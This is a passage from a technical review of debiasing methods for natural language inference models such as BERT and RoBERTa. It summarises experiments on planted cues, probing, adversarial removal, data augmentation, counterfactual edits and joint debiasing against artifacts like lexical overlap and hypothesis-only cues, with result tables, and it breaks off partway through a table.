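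The total description length rises from 3,877 for greater number to 7,180 for sum and 16,426 for factorisation. It hardly differs between the English tasks, at 461, 477 and 480 for 476 labels each, and guessing would give 476. Logical inference has almost the same description length as commonsense inference, yet BERT solved logical inference completely. Logical inference had 20,000 training pairs while commonsense inference had 2,080, so some of the apparent difficulty of commonsense inference may be due to a shortage of data.

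Label noise also affected which cue the models used. Ravichander and colleagues gave between 10% and 50% of the lexical-inference examples noisy labels. As noise increased, the untreated model and the one with confidence regularisation relied more on the targeted cue. Models trained with reweighting, the product of experts or deletion of the cued examples relied more on the hidden cue. Deletion had the largest effect, since it left no examples of the targeted cue to learn from. It was also harmed most when the cues were common, because little training data remained. Reweighting and the product of experts suppressed the targeted cue better as the dataset grew.

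Ravichander and colleagues repeated the three English tasks with DeBERTa-large, a larger and later model, to see whether their conclusions extend beyond BERT. They report largely similar behaviour, but their evidence is ambiguous because the figure's axes are labelled with the targeted cue while its caption refers to the hidden one. The figure therefore supports the claim that DeBERTa responds to debiasing much as BERT does, but it is weaker evidence that DeBERTa shifts to relying on a hidden cue.

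They also planted the targeted cue alone, so that the model had no hidden cue to fall back on. Debiasing again brought reliance on the targeted cue close to 0.5, but accuracy on cue-free items clearly improved only on the greater number task, where it rose from 86.7% to 95.5% with reweighting and 95.2% with the product of experts. On that task, the shortcut had apparently kept the model from performing as well as it could. In lexical inference, accuracy fell from 72.1% to between 65.8% and 70.7%. It stayed near 50% in factorisation and commonsense inference, so removing the only shortcut did not make BERT learn those tasks.

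### From planted cues to MNLI

The experiment shows that substitution can happen, and that it is more likely when the hidden cue is easy to detect, the task is hard for the model, and few training examples contradict the hidden cue. A benchmark study could not show this, because it could not rule out that the model was using some third cue.

These experiments don't show how often the same thing happens in MNLI. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up some generality by using tightly controlled datasets, that real datasets may have more than two artifacts, and that their tasks assume correct labels except in the noise experiment. They also designed their cues to be independent, whereas the habits of MNLI's crowd workers can make cues correlated.

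Real overlap is a much less useful shortcut than the planted version because full overlap is rare in MNLI's training pairs and does not always mean entailment. BERT can also do much of the task without it. The commonsense result, where BERT has learned nothing but cues, therefore poorly represents MNLI as a whole. It may better represent constructions that BERT hardly learns from MNLI, such as the passives in HANS. These differences may explain why the benchmark losses on untreated artifacts were a few points while reliance on the planted cue rose by as much as 0.3.

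Work on social stereotypes has found similar cross-effects outside NLI. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applies four mitigation techniques to ten language models and measures racial, religious, gender and profession-related bias with StereoSet, a benchmark of stereotypical preferences. Reducing one kind of bias frequently made another worse or made the models less coherent. Cross-effects therefore occur without planted cues, but a stereotype is not an accidental clue to a correct label, so how often they occurred in that study is weak evidence about MNLI.

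### Probing debiased models

Researchers can find out what debiasing changes by measuring a model's answers or by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the model's internal representation while the model's weights stay fixed. If a probe can easily predict whether two sentences overlap, the representation contains that information.

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) probed BERT models for three properties. One was whether the hypothesis contained any of 27 negative words, such as "no" and "nobody". The other two were the patterns behind HANS's lexical-overlap and subsequence rules. Half of the examples for each probe had the property.

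The main measure, compression, is based on description length. It is the number of bits needed to transmit the answers without any prediction, divided by the number needed with the probe's predictions. Compression is about 1 if the representation doesn't help, and it rises as the property becomes easier to extract.

The table shows their results for models trained on MNLI, averaged over five seeds. The treated models used a bias-only model built from overlap features. Each HANS column gives percent accuracy on the non-entailed pairs for one rule.

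| Model | Compression, overlap | HANS, lexical overlap | Compression, subsequence | HANS, subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | not tested | 1.9 | not tested |
| Fine-tuned, untreated | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Product of experts | 4.0 | 65.3 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.0 | 67.4 | 4.4 | 28.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made overlap and negative words easier to extract, and debiasing made them easier still. On SNLI, debiasing against hypothesis-only cues with either the product of experts or debiased focal loss raised compression from 3.5 to 5.2. Accuracy on the hard set rose from 80.5% to 82.4% with the product of experts and to 82.9% with debiased focal loss. The changes were smaller on MNLI, where compression rose from 2.4 to 2.6 with one method and 2.7 with the other.

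The HANS scores cover only non-entailed pairs, so they are weaker evidence of better judgement than the hard-set gains.

Mendelson and Belinkov also varied the strength of debiased focal loss from γ = 1 to γ = 4, and overlap became easier to extract as γ increased. The relation was less regular across different methods. They computed seven correlations between compression and improvement on a challenge set, each across six to eight debiased models. Six were positive, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76, but the correlation for negative words on MNLI was −0.26. Some individual models on SNLI were also exceptions. For example, confidence regularisation lowered compression for overlap from 4.6 to 4.2 but raised accuracy on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs from 48.4% to 62.0%.

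These results do not show what happens to an untreated artifact. Mendelson and Belinkov probed the models debiased with overlap features only for overlap and subsequence, and those debiased against hypothesis-only cues only for negative words. Their tables therefore do not show whether treating overlap makes negative words more or less extractable. They probed some models for all three properties, but the bias-only model for those was a weak network that targeted no named artifact, so none of the properties can be classed as treated or untreated.

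Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, used that kind of weak network for all their methods and found a similar pattern on MNLI:

| Method | Compression, overlap | Compression, subsequence | Compression, negative words | HANS accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 61.2 |
| Reweighting | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 66.2 |
| Product of experts | 3.7 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 67.3 |
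| Confidence regularisation | 4.3 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 64.9 |
| Contrastive method | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 68.3 |

The paper's own contrastive method changes the representations directly, pulling together examples that share a label but differ in their cues and pushing apart examples that have similar cues but different labels. It made all three properties harder to extract and gave the best HANS score. Confidence regularisation made them easiest to extract but gave the smallest improvement on HANS. Making an artifact more extractable is therefore neither necessary for better performance nor a guarantee of it.

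The contrastive method reduced information about both overlap and negation, but this does not establish that treating one artifact helps with others. Lyu and colleagues tested the MNLI models only on HANS, not on a hard set, so it is unknown whether the models' answers depended less on negative words.

### Relearning an artifact after adversarial removal

Some methods try to remove the artifact from the representation during training. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) tried this with InferSent on SNLI in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*. InferSent encodes the premise and hypothesis as separate vectors, then compares them. The researchers added an adversary, a classifier trained to predict the label from the hypothesis vector alone. At the same time, they trained the encoder that produces the vectors to make the adversary's predictions worse.

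Belinkov and colleagues found that hypothesis-only cues remained in the encoder's representations after adversarial training, even though the adversary's poor performance during training had suggested they were gone. They froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its hypothesis vectors, and this classifier performed almost as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model. Training had stopped only the original adversary from using the cues.

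A classifier reached 63.3% accuracy even on vectors from an encoder with random weights, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The pretrained word vectors fed into the encoder carry much of the relevant information, and adversarial training did not change them.

Belinkov and colleagues also tried swapping premises at random and penalising the encoder when the model still predicted the original label. With strong settings, a new classifier recovered less from this encoder than from the random encoder. But the version that did best on the validation set lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 78.3% on the SNLI test set and from 68.0% to 55.6% on the hard set. The method probably removed useful information about the hypothesis as well as misleading cues, because removing only the cues should not have lowered accuracy on the hard set so much.

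In *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020) used several adversaries at once. After training, they froze the encoder and trained 20 new linear classifiers on the hypothesis vectors. The table gives the accuracy of the best of these classifiers, in percent:

| Adversaries in training | Vector size 256 | Vector size 512 | Vector size about 1,000 | Vector size 2,048 |
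|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 65 | 66 | 66 |
| One | 44 | 52 | 58 | 62 |
| Five | 42 | 45 | 53 | 58 |
| Ten | 43 | 44 | 52 | 57 |
| Twenty | 44 | 44 | 52 | 53 |

Using more adversaries removed more of the artifact, and larger vectors required more adversaries. This helps explain the earlier failure, since Belinkov and colleagues used one adversary and vectors of size 2,048. But how much of the artifact a new classifier could still detect depended on the type of classifier. After Stacey and colleagues trained with ten linear adversaries at size 2,048, a new linear classifier reached 56% accuracy and a non-linear one reached 66%, which is as high as a linear classifier gets without adversarial training. Using non-linear adversaries as well lowered the non-linear classifier's accuracy only to 62%.

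Stacey and colleagues argue that if a type of classifier cannot relearn the artifact from a representation, the artifact will not influence a model that uses the same type of classifier on that representation. This guarantee is narrow because the relearning test uses only the hypothesis vector, while the NLI classifier also receives the premise vector and combinations of the two. Even the best result in the table is 42%, so some of the artifact remains.

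Removing more of the artifact was associated with better results on the hard set. One adversary raised accuracy by 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant, and 20 adversaries raised it by a statistically significant 1.6 points. But in a separate comparison on the same set, the product of experts gained 4.2 points and the 20 adversaries gained 1.7, although the product of experts is not designed to remove the artifact from the representation. It also lost 3.9 points on the full SNLI test set, where the adversaries gained 0.8. Neither adversarial study tested its models on HANS, so their results don't show whether removing hypothesis-only information changes how models use overlap.

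### Why extractable information need not affect predictions

A probe learns its own weights, which can differ completely from those the model uses to choose a label. Suppose a representation has two numbers, a and b, where a is 1 for pairs with full overlap and −1 for all others, and b measures how strongly the meaning of the premise supports the hypothesis. Overlap has no effect on the model's answer if its score for entailment is 0·a + 2·b, but a large effect if the score is 3·a + 2·b. A probe for overlap does equally well in both cases, because a is just as easy to find. To distinguish them, one has to change the overlap and see whether the answer changes.

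A model may also need to detect a cue to handle it correctly. It has to compare the words and their order to recognize that "The doctor saw the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer saw the doctor", and it has to retain the negation to understand a hypothesis containing "not". Mendelson and Belinkov accordingly say that it is not necessarily bad for a cue to be easier to extract from a model's representations.

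Debiasing could even reward a model for detecting the artifact. In Clark and colleagues' experiment with artificial tokens, the main model learned to lower the probability of the label the token indicated, which it could do only by recognising the token. Lyu and colleagues similarly argue that the usual methods change which labels a model associates with a cue but leave the cue in the representation. This would fit Mendelson and Belinkov's finding that nine general linguistic properties, such as tense and the number of the subject, became at most slightly easier to extract after debiasing, which means the representations had not simply become richer in every respect.

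Extractability still matters to behaviour. Lovering and colleagues found that models needed less evidence to adopt a feature that was easy to extract before fine-tuning, and *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the idea to reinforcement learning. Mendelson and Belinkov measured extractability after debiasing, so their results do not show that the debiased models use the cue. Such a model might quickly return to the cue if someone fine-tuned it again on data with the same artifact, but none of these studies tested that.

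## Experiments that change the training data

Loss-based methods can only adjust how much a model learns from the pairs already in its training set. If few of those pairs contradict an artifact, the model has few examples from which to learn not to rely on it. MNLI, for example, has only 261 pairs that contradict the strict overlap rule. Researchers can instead add, rewrite or remove pairs and then train the model in the ordinary way. The experiments only partly support the idea that new sentences, which differ from the old ones in many respects, help against several artifacts at once.

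### Swapping, substituting and paraphrasing

Liu and colleagues doubled the size of MNLI with automatically generated pairs and trained BERT on the result. They compared four ways of making the new pairs:

- **Swapping:** exchange the premise and the hypothesis. Contradictions keep their label, and an ensemble of large RoBERTa models labelled the other pairs.
- **Synonyms:** replace nouns, verbs and adjectives in the hypothesis with synonyms that suit the neighbouring words.
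- **Masked words:** hide 30% of the hypothesis's content words and fill the gaps with other words that a large BERT predicts.
- **Paraphrasing:** translate the hypothesis into German and back.

The scores are accuracies in percent, each the median of three runs. The stress-test row averages the tests for overlap, negation, length and spelling errors.

| Test | No new pairs | Swapping | Synonyms | Masked words | Paraphrasing |
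|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI hard set | 72.2 | 71.7 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 72.1 |
| Surface patterns | 73.9 | 72.8 | 72.0 | 72.8 | 74.6 |
| HANS | 63.8 | 63.5 | 62.4 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Misleading words | 65.4 | 67.4 | 65.8 | 65.9 | 66.4 |
| Word relations | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |
| Swapped sentences | 82.6 | 86.8 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Stress tests | 63.5 | 66.5 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 64.8 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | 83.7 | 83.5 | 83.6 | 83.7 |

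Swapping helped most on its matched test, the swapped-sentence test. It also raised the stress-test average by three points but left the HANS score flat. Liu and colleagues thought swapping might also weaken hypothesis-only cues, because the telltale words would appear in premises too. Scores on both tests of those cues fell slightly instead. The original pairs are still in the training set, and "nobody" in their hypotheses predicts contradiction as strongly as before.

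Paraphrasing was the only method that noticeably improved accuracy on HANS. Its gain of 2.7 points is only slightly larger than the noise expected between two such medians if BERT's scores vary as much as in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, where the standard deviation between runs was about 2.5 points. Back-translation changes some of the words that a hypothesis copies from its premise, so entailed pairs with full overlap probably make up a smaller share of the enlarged training set. But BERT may also simply have answered "entailment" less often, which can't be determined from overall accuracy.

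Training on the synonym pairs lowered accuracy on the SNLI hard set by 2.4 points, which is more than chance would easily produce. Wrong labels may be one reason, although accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs did not fall. Three annotators checked 50 pairs from each method and agreed with the label on 82% of the synonym pairs and 93% of the paraphrases. The synonym method may also have lowered accuracy because it leaves words such as "no" and "never" in place, so the new pairs repeat those cues with the same labels.

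### Merging datasets

Liu and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on four NLI datasets together, about 1.35 million pairs in total. Besides MNLI and SNLI, they used Diverse NLI (DNLI), which recasts other language tasks as NLI, and Adversarial NLI (ANLI), whose annotators wrote pairs to fool a model.

| Training data | SNLI hard set | Surface patterns | HANS | Average of the seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
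| MNLI | 76.6 | 80.9 | 72.0 | 77.8 |
| SNLI | 82.2 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 73.5 |
| MNLI and SNLI | 82.8 | 80.1 | 73.3 | 79.4 |
| MNLI, SNLI and DNLI | 82.7 | 79.8 | 75.1 | 79.3 |
| All four | 82.6 | 81.7 | 77.0 | 80.7 |

The six-point gain on the SNLI hard set is weak evidence about artifacts. It probably comes mainly from the training and test sentences now sharing a source. A model trained on SNLI alone already scores 82.2% on this set, although SNLI contains the cues the set is meant to counter. On the surface patterns, which come from MNLI, the SNLI model does far worse than the MNLI model. Without the SNLI hard set, the average gain falls from 2.9 to 2.4 points.

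The five-point gain on HANS is more interesting, because none of the four datasets resembles its template sentences. The gain built up in steps of less than two points, each of which could be noise, since *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* reports a standard deviation of about three points on HANS for the same RoBERTa model. The larger RoBERTa did not improve on HANS, scoring 80.0% when trained on MNLI alone and 79.6% when trained on all four datasets.

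### Generating data without the known correlations

Wu and colleagues, who wrote that 2022 paper, tried to weaken many correlations at once. They first chose features that should not predict the label:

- every single word and every pair of neighbouring words, counted separately for premise and hypothesis
- the length of the hypothesis, and its ratio to the length of the premise
- the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise
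- the prediction of a BERT model that sees only the hypothesis

To measure how strongly a feature x goes with a label l, they compare the label's share among the n pairs with that feature, p̂(l | x), to the one third expected if the feature carried no information:

z(x, l) = (p̂(l | x) − 1/3) / √((1/3)(2/3) / n)

A word that appears in 900 pairs, 600 of them contradictions, has a z of about 21. A feature that appears in 90,000 pairs, only 40% of them contradictions, has a z of about 42, so a weak but common cue can rank above a strong but rare one. In SNLI, "nobody" in the hypothesis has a z of 68 for contradiction, and full overlap has a z of 117 for entailment. The hypothesis-only model's predictions have a z above 420 for every label.

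Wu and colleagues then built new training sets in four steps:

1. They trained GPT-2, a text-generating model, to produce a premise, a label and a hypothesis in that order. An extra term in the loss lowered the probability of each hypothesis under the wrong labels.
2. They trained the generator further to avoid the correlations, by penalising the words that contributed to them.
3. They sampled four to five million pairs and kept those whose label received a probability above 0.95 from a large RoBERTa model trained on the original data.
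4. They added the pairs in batches. Before each batch, they listed the 20 features with the highest z for each label in the dataset so far, and rejected any new pair that had one of the features listed for its own label.

The second step was necessary because the ordinary generator had learned the artifacts. On SNLI, the final filter would have rejected about 85% of that generator's output.

The "augmented" version of the new data keeps all of MNLI and adds generated pairs that pass the filter. The "sequential" version filters MNLI too before adding generated pairs. Both contain about 744,000 pairs. A third version, which filters the two sources separately, gave similar results. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent on the test suite of Liu and colleagues, averaged over five runs:

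| Test | Original MNLI | Augmented | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI hard set | 70.3 | 73.1 | 71.7 |
| Surface patterns | 73.7 | 76.1 | 77.8 |
| HANS | 53.5 | 61.8 | 66.9 |
| Misleading words | 64.8 | 69.1 | 71.1 |
| Word relations | 85.5 | 86.9 | 89.1 |
| Swapped sentences | 81.6 | 83.1 | 82.3 |
| Stress tests | 69.2 | 70.1 | 69.3 |
| Average | 71.2 | 74.3 | 75.4 |

These gains are the broadest of any experiment described so far. In a separate evaluation on HANS, the sequential data raised accuracy from 54.4% to 67.7%. BERT also improved on the hard part of MNLI's development set, from 76.4% to 78.9%. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs fell by about 1.5 points with the sequential data and rose by about one point with the augmented data.

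But most of these tests are matched tests. Wu and colleagues chose overlap, length, individual words and hypothesis-only predictions in advance, and the tests with clear gains either target those features or, like the word-relation tests, use pairs that share most of their words. The swapped sentences and the stress tests for negation and spelling are further from the chosen features. Training on the sequential data raised scores by 0.7 points on the swapped sentences and 0.1 on the stress tests as a whole, both less than the standard deviation between runs. Wu and colleagues write that their data improved performance in all categories. The averages did rise, but the improvement on these two tests is uncertain.

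The gain on HANS is also measured from a baseline about ten points lower than that of Liu and colleagues, whose paraphrases alone brought BERT to 66.5%, almost the same score as with the sequential data. Scores varied a good deal between runs, with standard deviations of 3.5 to 5.9 points for the new datasets, and the paper does not give separate scores for entailed and non-entailed pairs.

The extra data alone does not explain the results on hypothesis-only cues. Wu and colleagues trained models on several versions of SNLI and tested them on its hard set, where the original data gave 80.3%. Adding over three million pairs from the ordinary generator raised the score only to 80.8%. A sequential dataset cut to the size of SNLI reached 82.4%. Filtering SNLI alone left 127,000 pairs, less than a quarter of the data, and gave 80.5%. Both the filter and the new pairs seem to matter, but they did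 not run this comparison on HANS.

They also trained BERT on the new data with the product of experts instead of the ordinary loss. For SNLI they used the sequential data and for MNLI the augmented data:

| Test | Neither | Product of experts | New data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI hard set (trained on SNLI) | 80.3 | 82.9 | 82.8 | 84.5 |
| MNLI hard set, development | 76.4 | 78.4 | 79.0 | 80.5 |
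| HANS (trained on MNLI) | 54.4 | 63.4 | 62.6 | 68.8 |

The gain from combining the two methods is nearly the sum of their separate gains, so the new data apparently leaves some of the artifact for the product of experts to correct. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because each product-of-experts score comes from a single run. On HANS, the combined score is only about one standard deviation above the average for the new data alone. Wu and colleagues also tuned the settings separately for each test, so the best scores in the last column do not all come from one model.

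The new data helped stronger models less. The average over the seven tests rose by 2.3 points for RoBERTa-base and by 0.9 points for RoBERTa-large. RoBERTa-large's score on HANS rose from 75.7% to 78.7%.

### Teaching one construction

A narrower experiment shows more clearly how far the effects of a data change extend. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) asked whether BERT fails on HANS because it didn't learn the relevant grammar in pretraining, or because it learned the grammar but sees too few MNLI pairs in which grammar matters. If the second explanation is correct, training on a few examples of one construction should also help with others.

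In their best method, Min and colleagues took a hypothesis from MNLI, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", and used it as a new premise. They swapped its subject and object to make the new hypothesis, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labeled the pair neutral. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and trained BERT 15 times on each version. The largest addition is only about 0.3% of the training data, and accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%.

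The table compares the largest addition with 100 runs on unchanged MNLI (accuracy on HANS in percent):

| Rule | Entailed, before | Entailed, after | Non-entailed, before | Non-entailed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 96 | 77 | 28 | 73 |
| Subsequence | 99 | 85 | 5 | 23 |
| Constituent | 99 | 97 | 13 | 18 |

On lexical overlap, BERT got better at distinguishing entailed from non-entailed pairs. Its wrong "entailment" answers fell by about 60% and its correct ones by 20%. On the subsequence rule, the wrong ones fell by 19% and the correct ones by 14%, so most of that change came from BERT answering "entailment" less often, whether or not it was correct. Overall accuracy on HANS rose from 57% to 62%.

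Among the non-entailed overlap pairs, accuracy on those with subject and object exchanged rose from 19% to 100%. It also rose on constructions that were missing from the new training pairs: from 41% to 89% with prepositional phrases, from 33% to 83% with relative clauses and from 45% to 81% with conjunctions. Adding randomly shuffled sentences with random labels did not have this effect. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already represented much of the relevant grammar and needed only a little extra training to use it.

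Passives are the exception. Accuracy rose only from 1% to 13% on non-entailed pairs such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". On entailed passives, where the two nouns swap places, it fell from 100% to 67%. After the change to its training data, BERT therefore accepted the wrong reading of a passive more often than the right one. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT's pretraining may not represent passives well. Adding passive sentences to the training data did not help on these pairs.

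BERT could also have learned a new shortcut, since in every added pair the words change order and the label is non-entailment. A model that connected the two would improve on the overlap constructions in which the order changes, but not on non-entailed passives or the subsequence and constituent rules, where the hypothesis keeps the order of the premise. The results largely fit this pattern, but order cannot be the whole explanation. BERT still labeled most entailed pairs with a changed order as entailment, and it improved from 2% to 50% on pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", where the order stays the same.

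Training on one construction can help a model with related ones, but the benefit was weak even for the other two HANS rules. Min and colleagues did not test hypothesis-only cues.

### Editing pairs to flip the label

Counterfactual editing could in principle address every artifact without anyone identifying it first. Kaushik and colleagues (2020) gave crowd workers pairs from SNLI and asked them to edit the pairs as little as possible so that a different label became correct. If the premise describes two children eating pizza, for example, changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis turns an entailment into a contradiction.

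Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use a simple linear model to explain why counterfactual augmentation should work and how it can fail. A feature that the editor leaves unchanged appears once with the original label and once with the new one, so it no longer predicts the label across the two pairs, and the model gives it no weight. If the editor changes everything that determines the label and nothing else, all the artifacts lose their predictive power at once.

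Real features that the editors leave alone also lose their correlation with the label. If editors always change the verb, a matching number ("two children" in both sentences) appears equally often with both labels, and the model learns to ignore numbers. Joshi and He prove that when the edited features carry too small a share of the real signal, the model performs worse than one trained without edits.

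To test this on real edits, they sorted the crowd workers' changes into types and trained RoBERTa on 700 SNLI pairs plus their 700 edited versions, all of one type. The baseline had 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. "Lexical" edits replace a few words with others of the same grammatical category, "insert" edits only add words, and "phrase" edits replace short phrases. Each score is the mean accuracy of five runs in percent, with tests of the same type as the training edits in bold:

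| Training data | Lexical | Insert | Phrase | Quantifier | Negation | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | **79.7** | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insert edits | 67.8 | **79.3** | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | **75.3** | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

In Joshi and He's experiments, training on lexical edits improved accuracy on lexical edits but lowered it on all five other types. Training on insert edits improved accuracy on insert edits but lowered it on every other type except deletions, with a 14-point drop on negation. Training on phrase edits, a broader category, transferred better. When they kept the total at 1,400 pairs, accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more types of edits.

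The edits also strengthened known artifacts. In the counterfactual data, contradictions make up a larger share of pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis than they do in the original SNLI data, and entailments make up a larger share of pairs with more than 90% overlap. Workers presumably inserted "not" to create contradictions and kept most of the words they were given. Training on the counterfactual data gave 49.6% accuracy on the negation stress test, compared with 57.5% for the same amount of ordinary SNLI data. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, the accuracies were 55.7% and 63.3%. Both gaps are at least about three times their standard error.

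In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) had already found the same weakness in RoBERTa models trained on the full set of 8,300 original and edited pairs. These models did no better on MNLI than models trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. On the negation stress test, they did worse even than models trained on only the 1,700 original pairs that the workers had edited. Minimal edits also make the data more repetitive. The counterfactual set contains about 70% as many different four-word sequences as the ordinary set of the same size.

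Neither study's results show whether the stronger overlap artifact affected accuracy on HANS. Joshi and He's models got fewer than 10% of the non-entailed pairs right with either kind of data, and Huang and colleagues' models got fewer than 3% of such pairs right. RoBERTa almost always follows the overlap rule when trained on so few examples, so accuracy could not fall much further.

### Language models as editors

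Language models can now write the counterfactuals. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) uses GPT-5 mini to change the premise while keeping the hypothesis fixed. A hypothesis with "nobody is" then appears once as a contradiction and once as an entailment, so the phrase predicts neither label.

The method scores two-word phrases in SNLI hypotheses by how strongly they are associated with one label, multiplying the logarithm of a phrase's frequency by log [p(label | words) / p(label)]. It selects training pairs that contain any of the 20 highest-scoring phrases, and keeps a new premise only if it passes checks by two language models. In each epoch, a small ELECTRA model trains on 14,631 original pairs, their 14,631 counterfactuals and a fresh random sample of 29,262 SNLI pairs.

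Román Jaimes measured consistency, the share of cases where the model correctly labels both the original pair and its counterfactual. Consistency rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. Without the random SNLI pairs, consistency was the same, but accuracy on ordinary pairs dropped to 84.1%.

The test covers one artifact, phrases in the hypothesis that give away the label. Its 468 cases were generated the same way as the training data, so some of the gain may come from the model's familiarity with premises that GPT-5 mini edits. Román Jaimes did not test the model on HANS or any other measure of overlap or length.

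The method could strengthen the overlap artifact, so overlap would be worth testing. GPT-5 mini is instructed to confirm the details of the hypothesis when the new label is entailment. In one example, the hypothesis mentions a tall human, and the edit adds the word "tall" to the premise. Such edits increase overlap in exactly the pairs that become entailments.

### Balancing thousands of words at once

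If the trouble with these methods is that each one varies too few features, a natural remedy is to vary many more. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, did this for single words. They looked for a weight qᵢ for each training pair i such that, for every common word w and every label y,

Σ qᵢ over pairs with w and label y / Σ qᵢ over all pairs with w = 1/(number of labels)

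The procedure aims to weight the training examples so that individual words no longer predict any label by themselves. It applies this condition to every word that occurs at least 100 times and appears with every label. No set of weights is likely to satisfy thousands of such conditions exactly, so an optimiser minimises the total squared error. The weighting reduced the overall imbalance in SNLI and in two datasets of question pairs and question-answer pairs, but not in MNLI.

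Serrano and colleagues test whether a model still uses the words by taking the 50 words most strongly linked to each label and comparing the model's accuracy on test pairs that have the word's usual label with its accuracy on pairs that have a different one. A model that ignores the words should be equally accurate on both groups, unless one is harder for other reasons. Large RoBERTa models trained on the original SNLI were more accurate on pairs with the usual label (p ≤ 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷).

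Training on the reweighted data reduced this bias somewhat, but Serrano and colleagues still found strong evidence of it, even in models without any pretraining. They suggest that too few different examples carry the unusual labels. In SNLI, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and 13 other pairs. To balance the three labels, each of the 13 would need on average about 364 times the weight of a contradiction. Weighting 13 pairs this heavily is a poor substitute for training on thousands of different ones.

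The reweighting also strengthened the link between labels and pairs of neighbouring words. For example, particular phrases in the 13 heavily weighted sentence pairs became much more strongly associated with those pairs' labels. Serrano and colleagues conclude that it is probably not feasible to reduce bias in simple and more complex features at the same time, and that a large model can recover the original correlations from the complex features.

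This experiment also shows how similar changing the data is to changing the loss. Serrano and colleagues describe their method as an intervention on the data, but in training the weights simply multiply each pair's loss, as they do in the reweighting of Clark and colleagues. Their weights come from word counts instead of a bias-only model. Adding new pairs can do more than either kind of weighting because it can supply evidence that the original data lacks, as the few hundred pairs with exchanged subjects and objects did for BERT. Both adding pairs and weighting them act on the features that someone chose to vary, though, and the remaining features end up with whatever link to the label the new pairs or weights happen to give them.

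## Training against several named artifacts at once

A treatment acts on features that researchers chose, so the direct way to cover more artifacts is to choose more features. In joint debiasing, researchers build a separate bias-only model for each known artifact and train one main model against all of them. Two studies tried this with BERT on MNLI and got opposite results. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues treated two artifacts and improved BERT's scores on both matched tests. Liu and colleagues treated three, and both of their joint training methods left BERT with a lower score on HANS than it had without treatment.

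### Ways of combining bias-only models

Suppose there are m bias-only models, which the papers often call experts. Let bⱼ(k) be the probability that expert j gives label k, p(k) the main model's probability for that label, and y the correct label. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues extend the product of experts by multiplying all the predictions together:

q(k) = p(k) · Πⱼ bⱼ(k) / Σᵢ p(i) · Πⱼ bⱼ(i)

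Training minimises −log q(y), as with a single expert. Liu and colleagues use the same formula and call it AddProduct, because their code adds the logarithms of the probabilities. An expert that gives every label the same probability cancels out, so if a pair contains only one of the cues, the other experts have little effect on q(y).

For debiased focal loss, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues average the experts instead:

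loss = (1 − (1/m) Σⱼ bⱼ(y))^γ × (−log p(y))

Here an expert with no useful information about a pair does affect its weight. If one expert gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the other gives each of the three labels a third, the average for the correct label is 0.62. With γ = 2, the pair gets a weight of 0.15, whereas the first expert alone would have given it 0.01. A pair loses nearly all its weight only if every expert gives the correct label a high probability.

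Liu and colleagues also multiply the example weights, a method they call MixWeight:

loss = Πⱼ (1 − bⱼ(y)) × (−log p(y))

In this case one confident expert is enough to remove a pair from training almost entirely, whatever the others predict.

For their last method, BestEnsemble, they train three main models with ordinary reweighting, one against each artifact, and combine the models' predictions at test time.

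A single bias-only model could also take the features of several artifacts as input, as the handcrafted model of He and colleagues does. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues decided against this because such a model could learn relations between the biased features. One advantage of a single model, though, is that it would count a cue only once even if the cue shows up in several features.

### Two artifacts

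Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues combined their hypothesis-only expert with their overlap expert. The table compares the joint models with models treated only for the artifact that each test targets (accuracy in percent):

| Test | Method | Untreated | Treated for that artifact alone | Treated for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI hard set | Product of experts | 77.6 | 79.2 | 78.6 |
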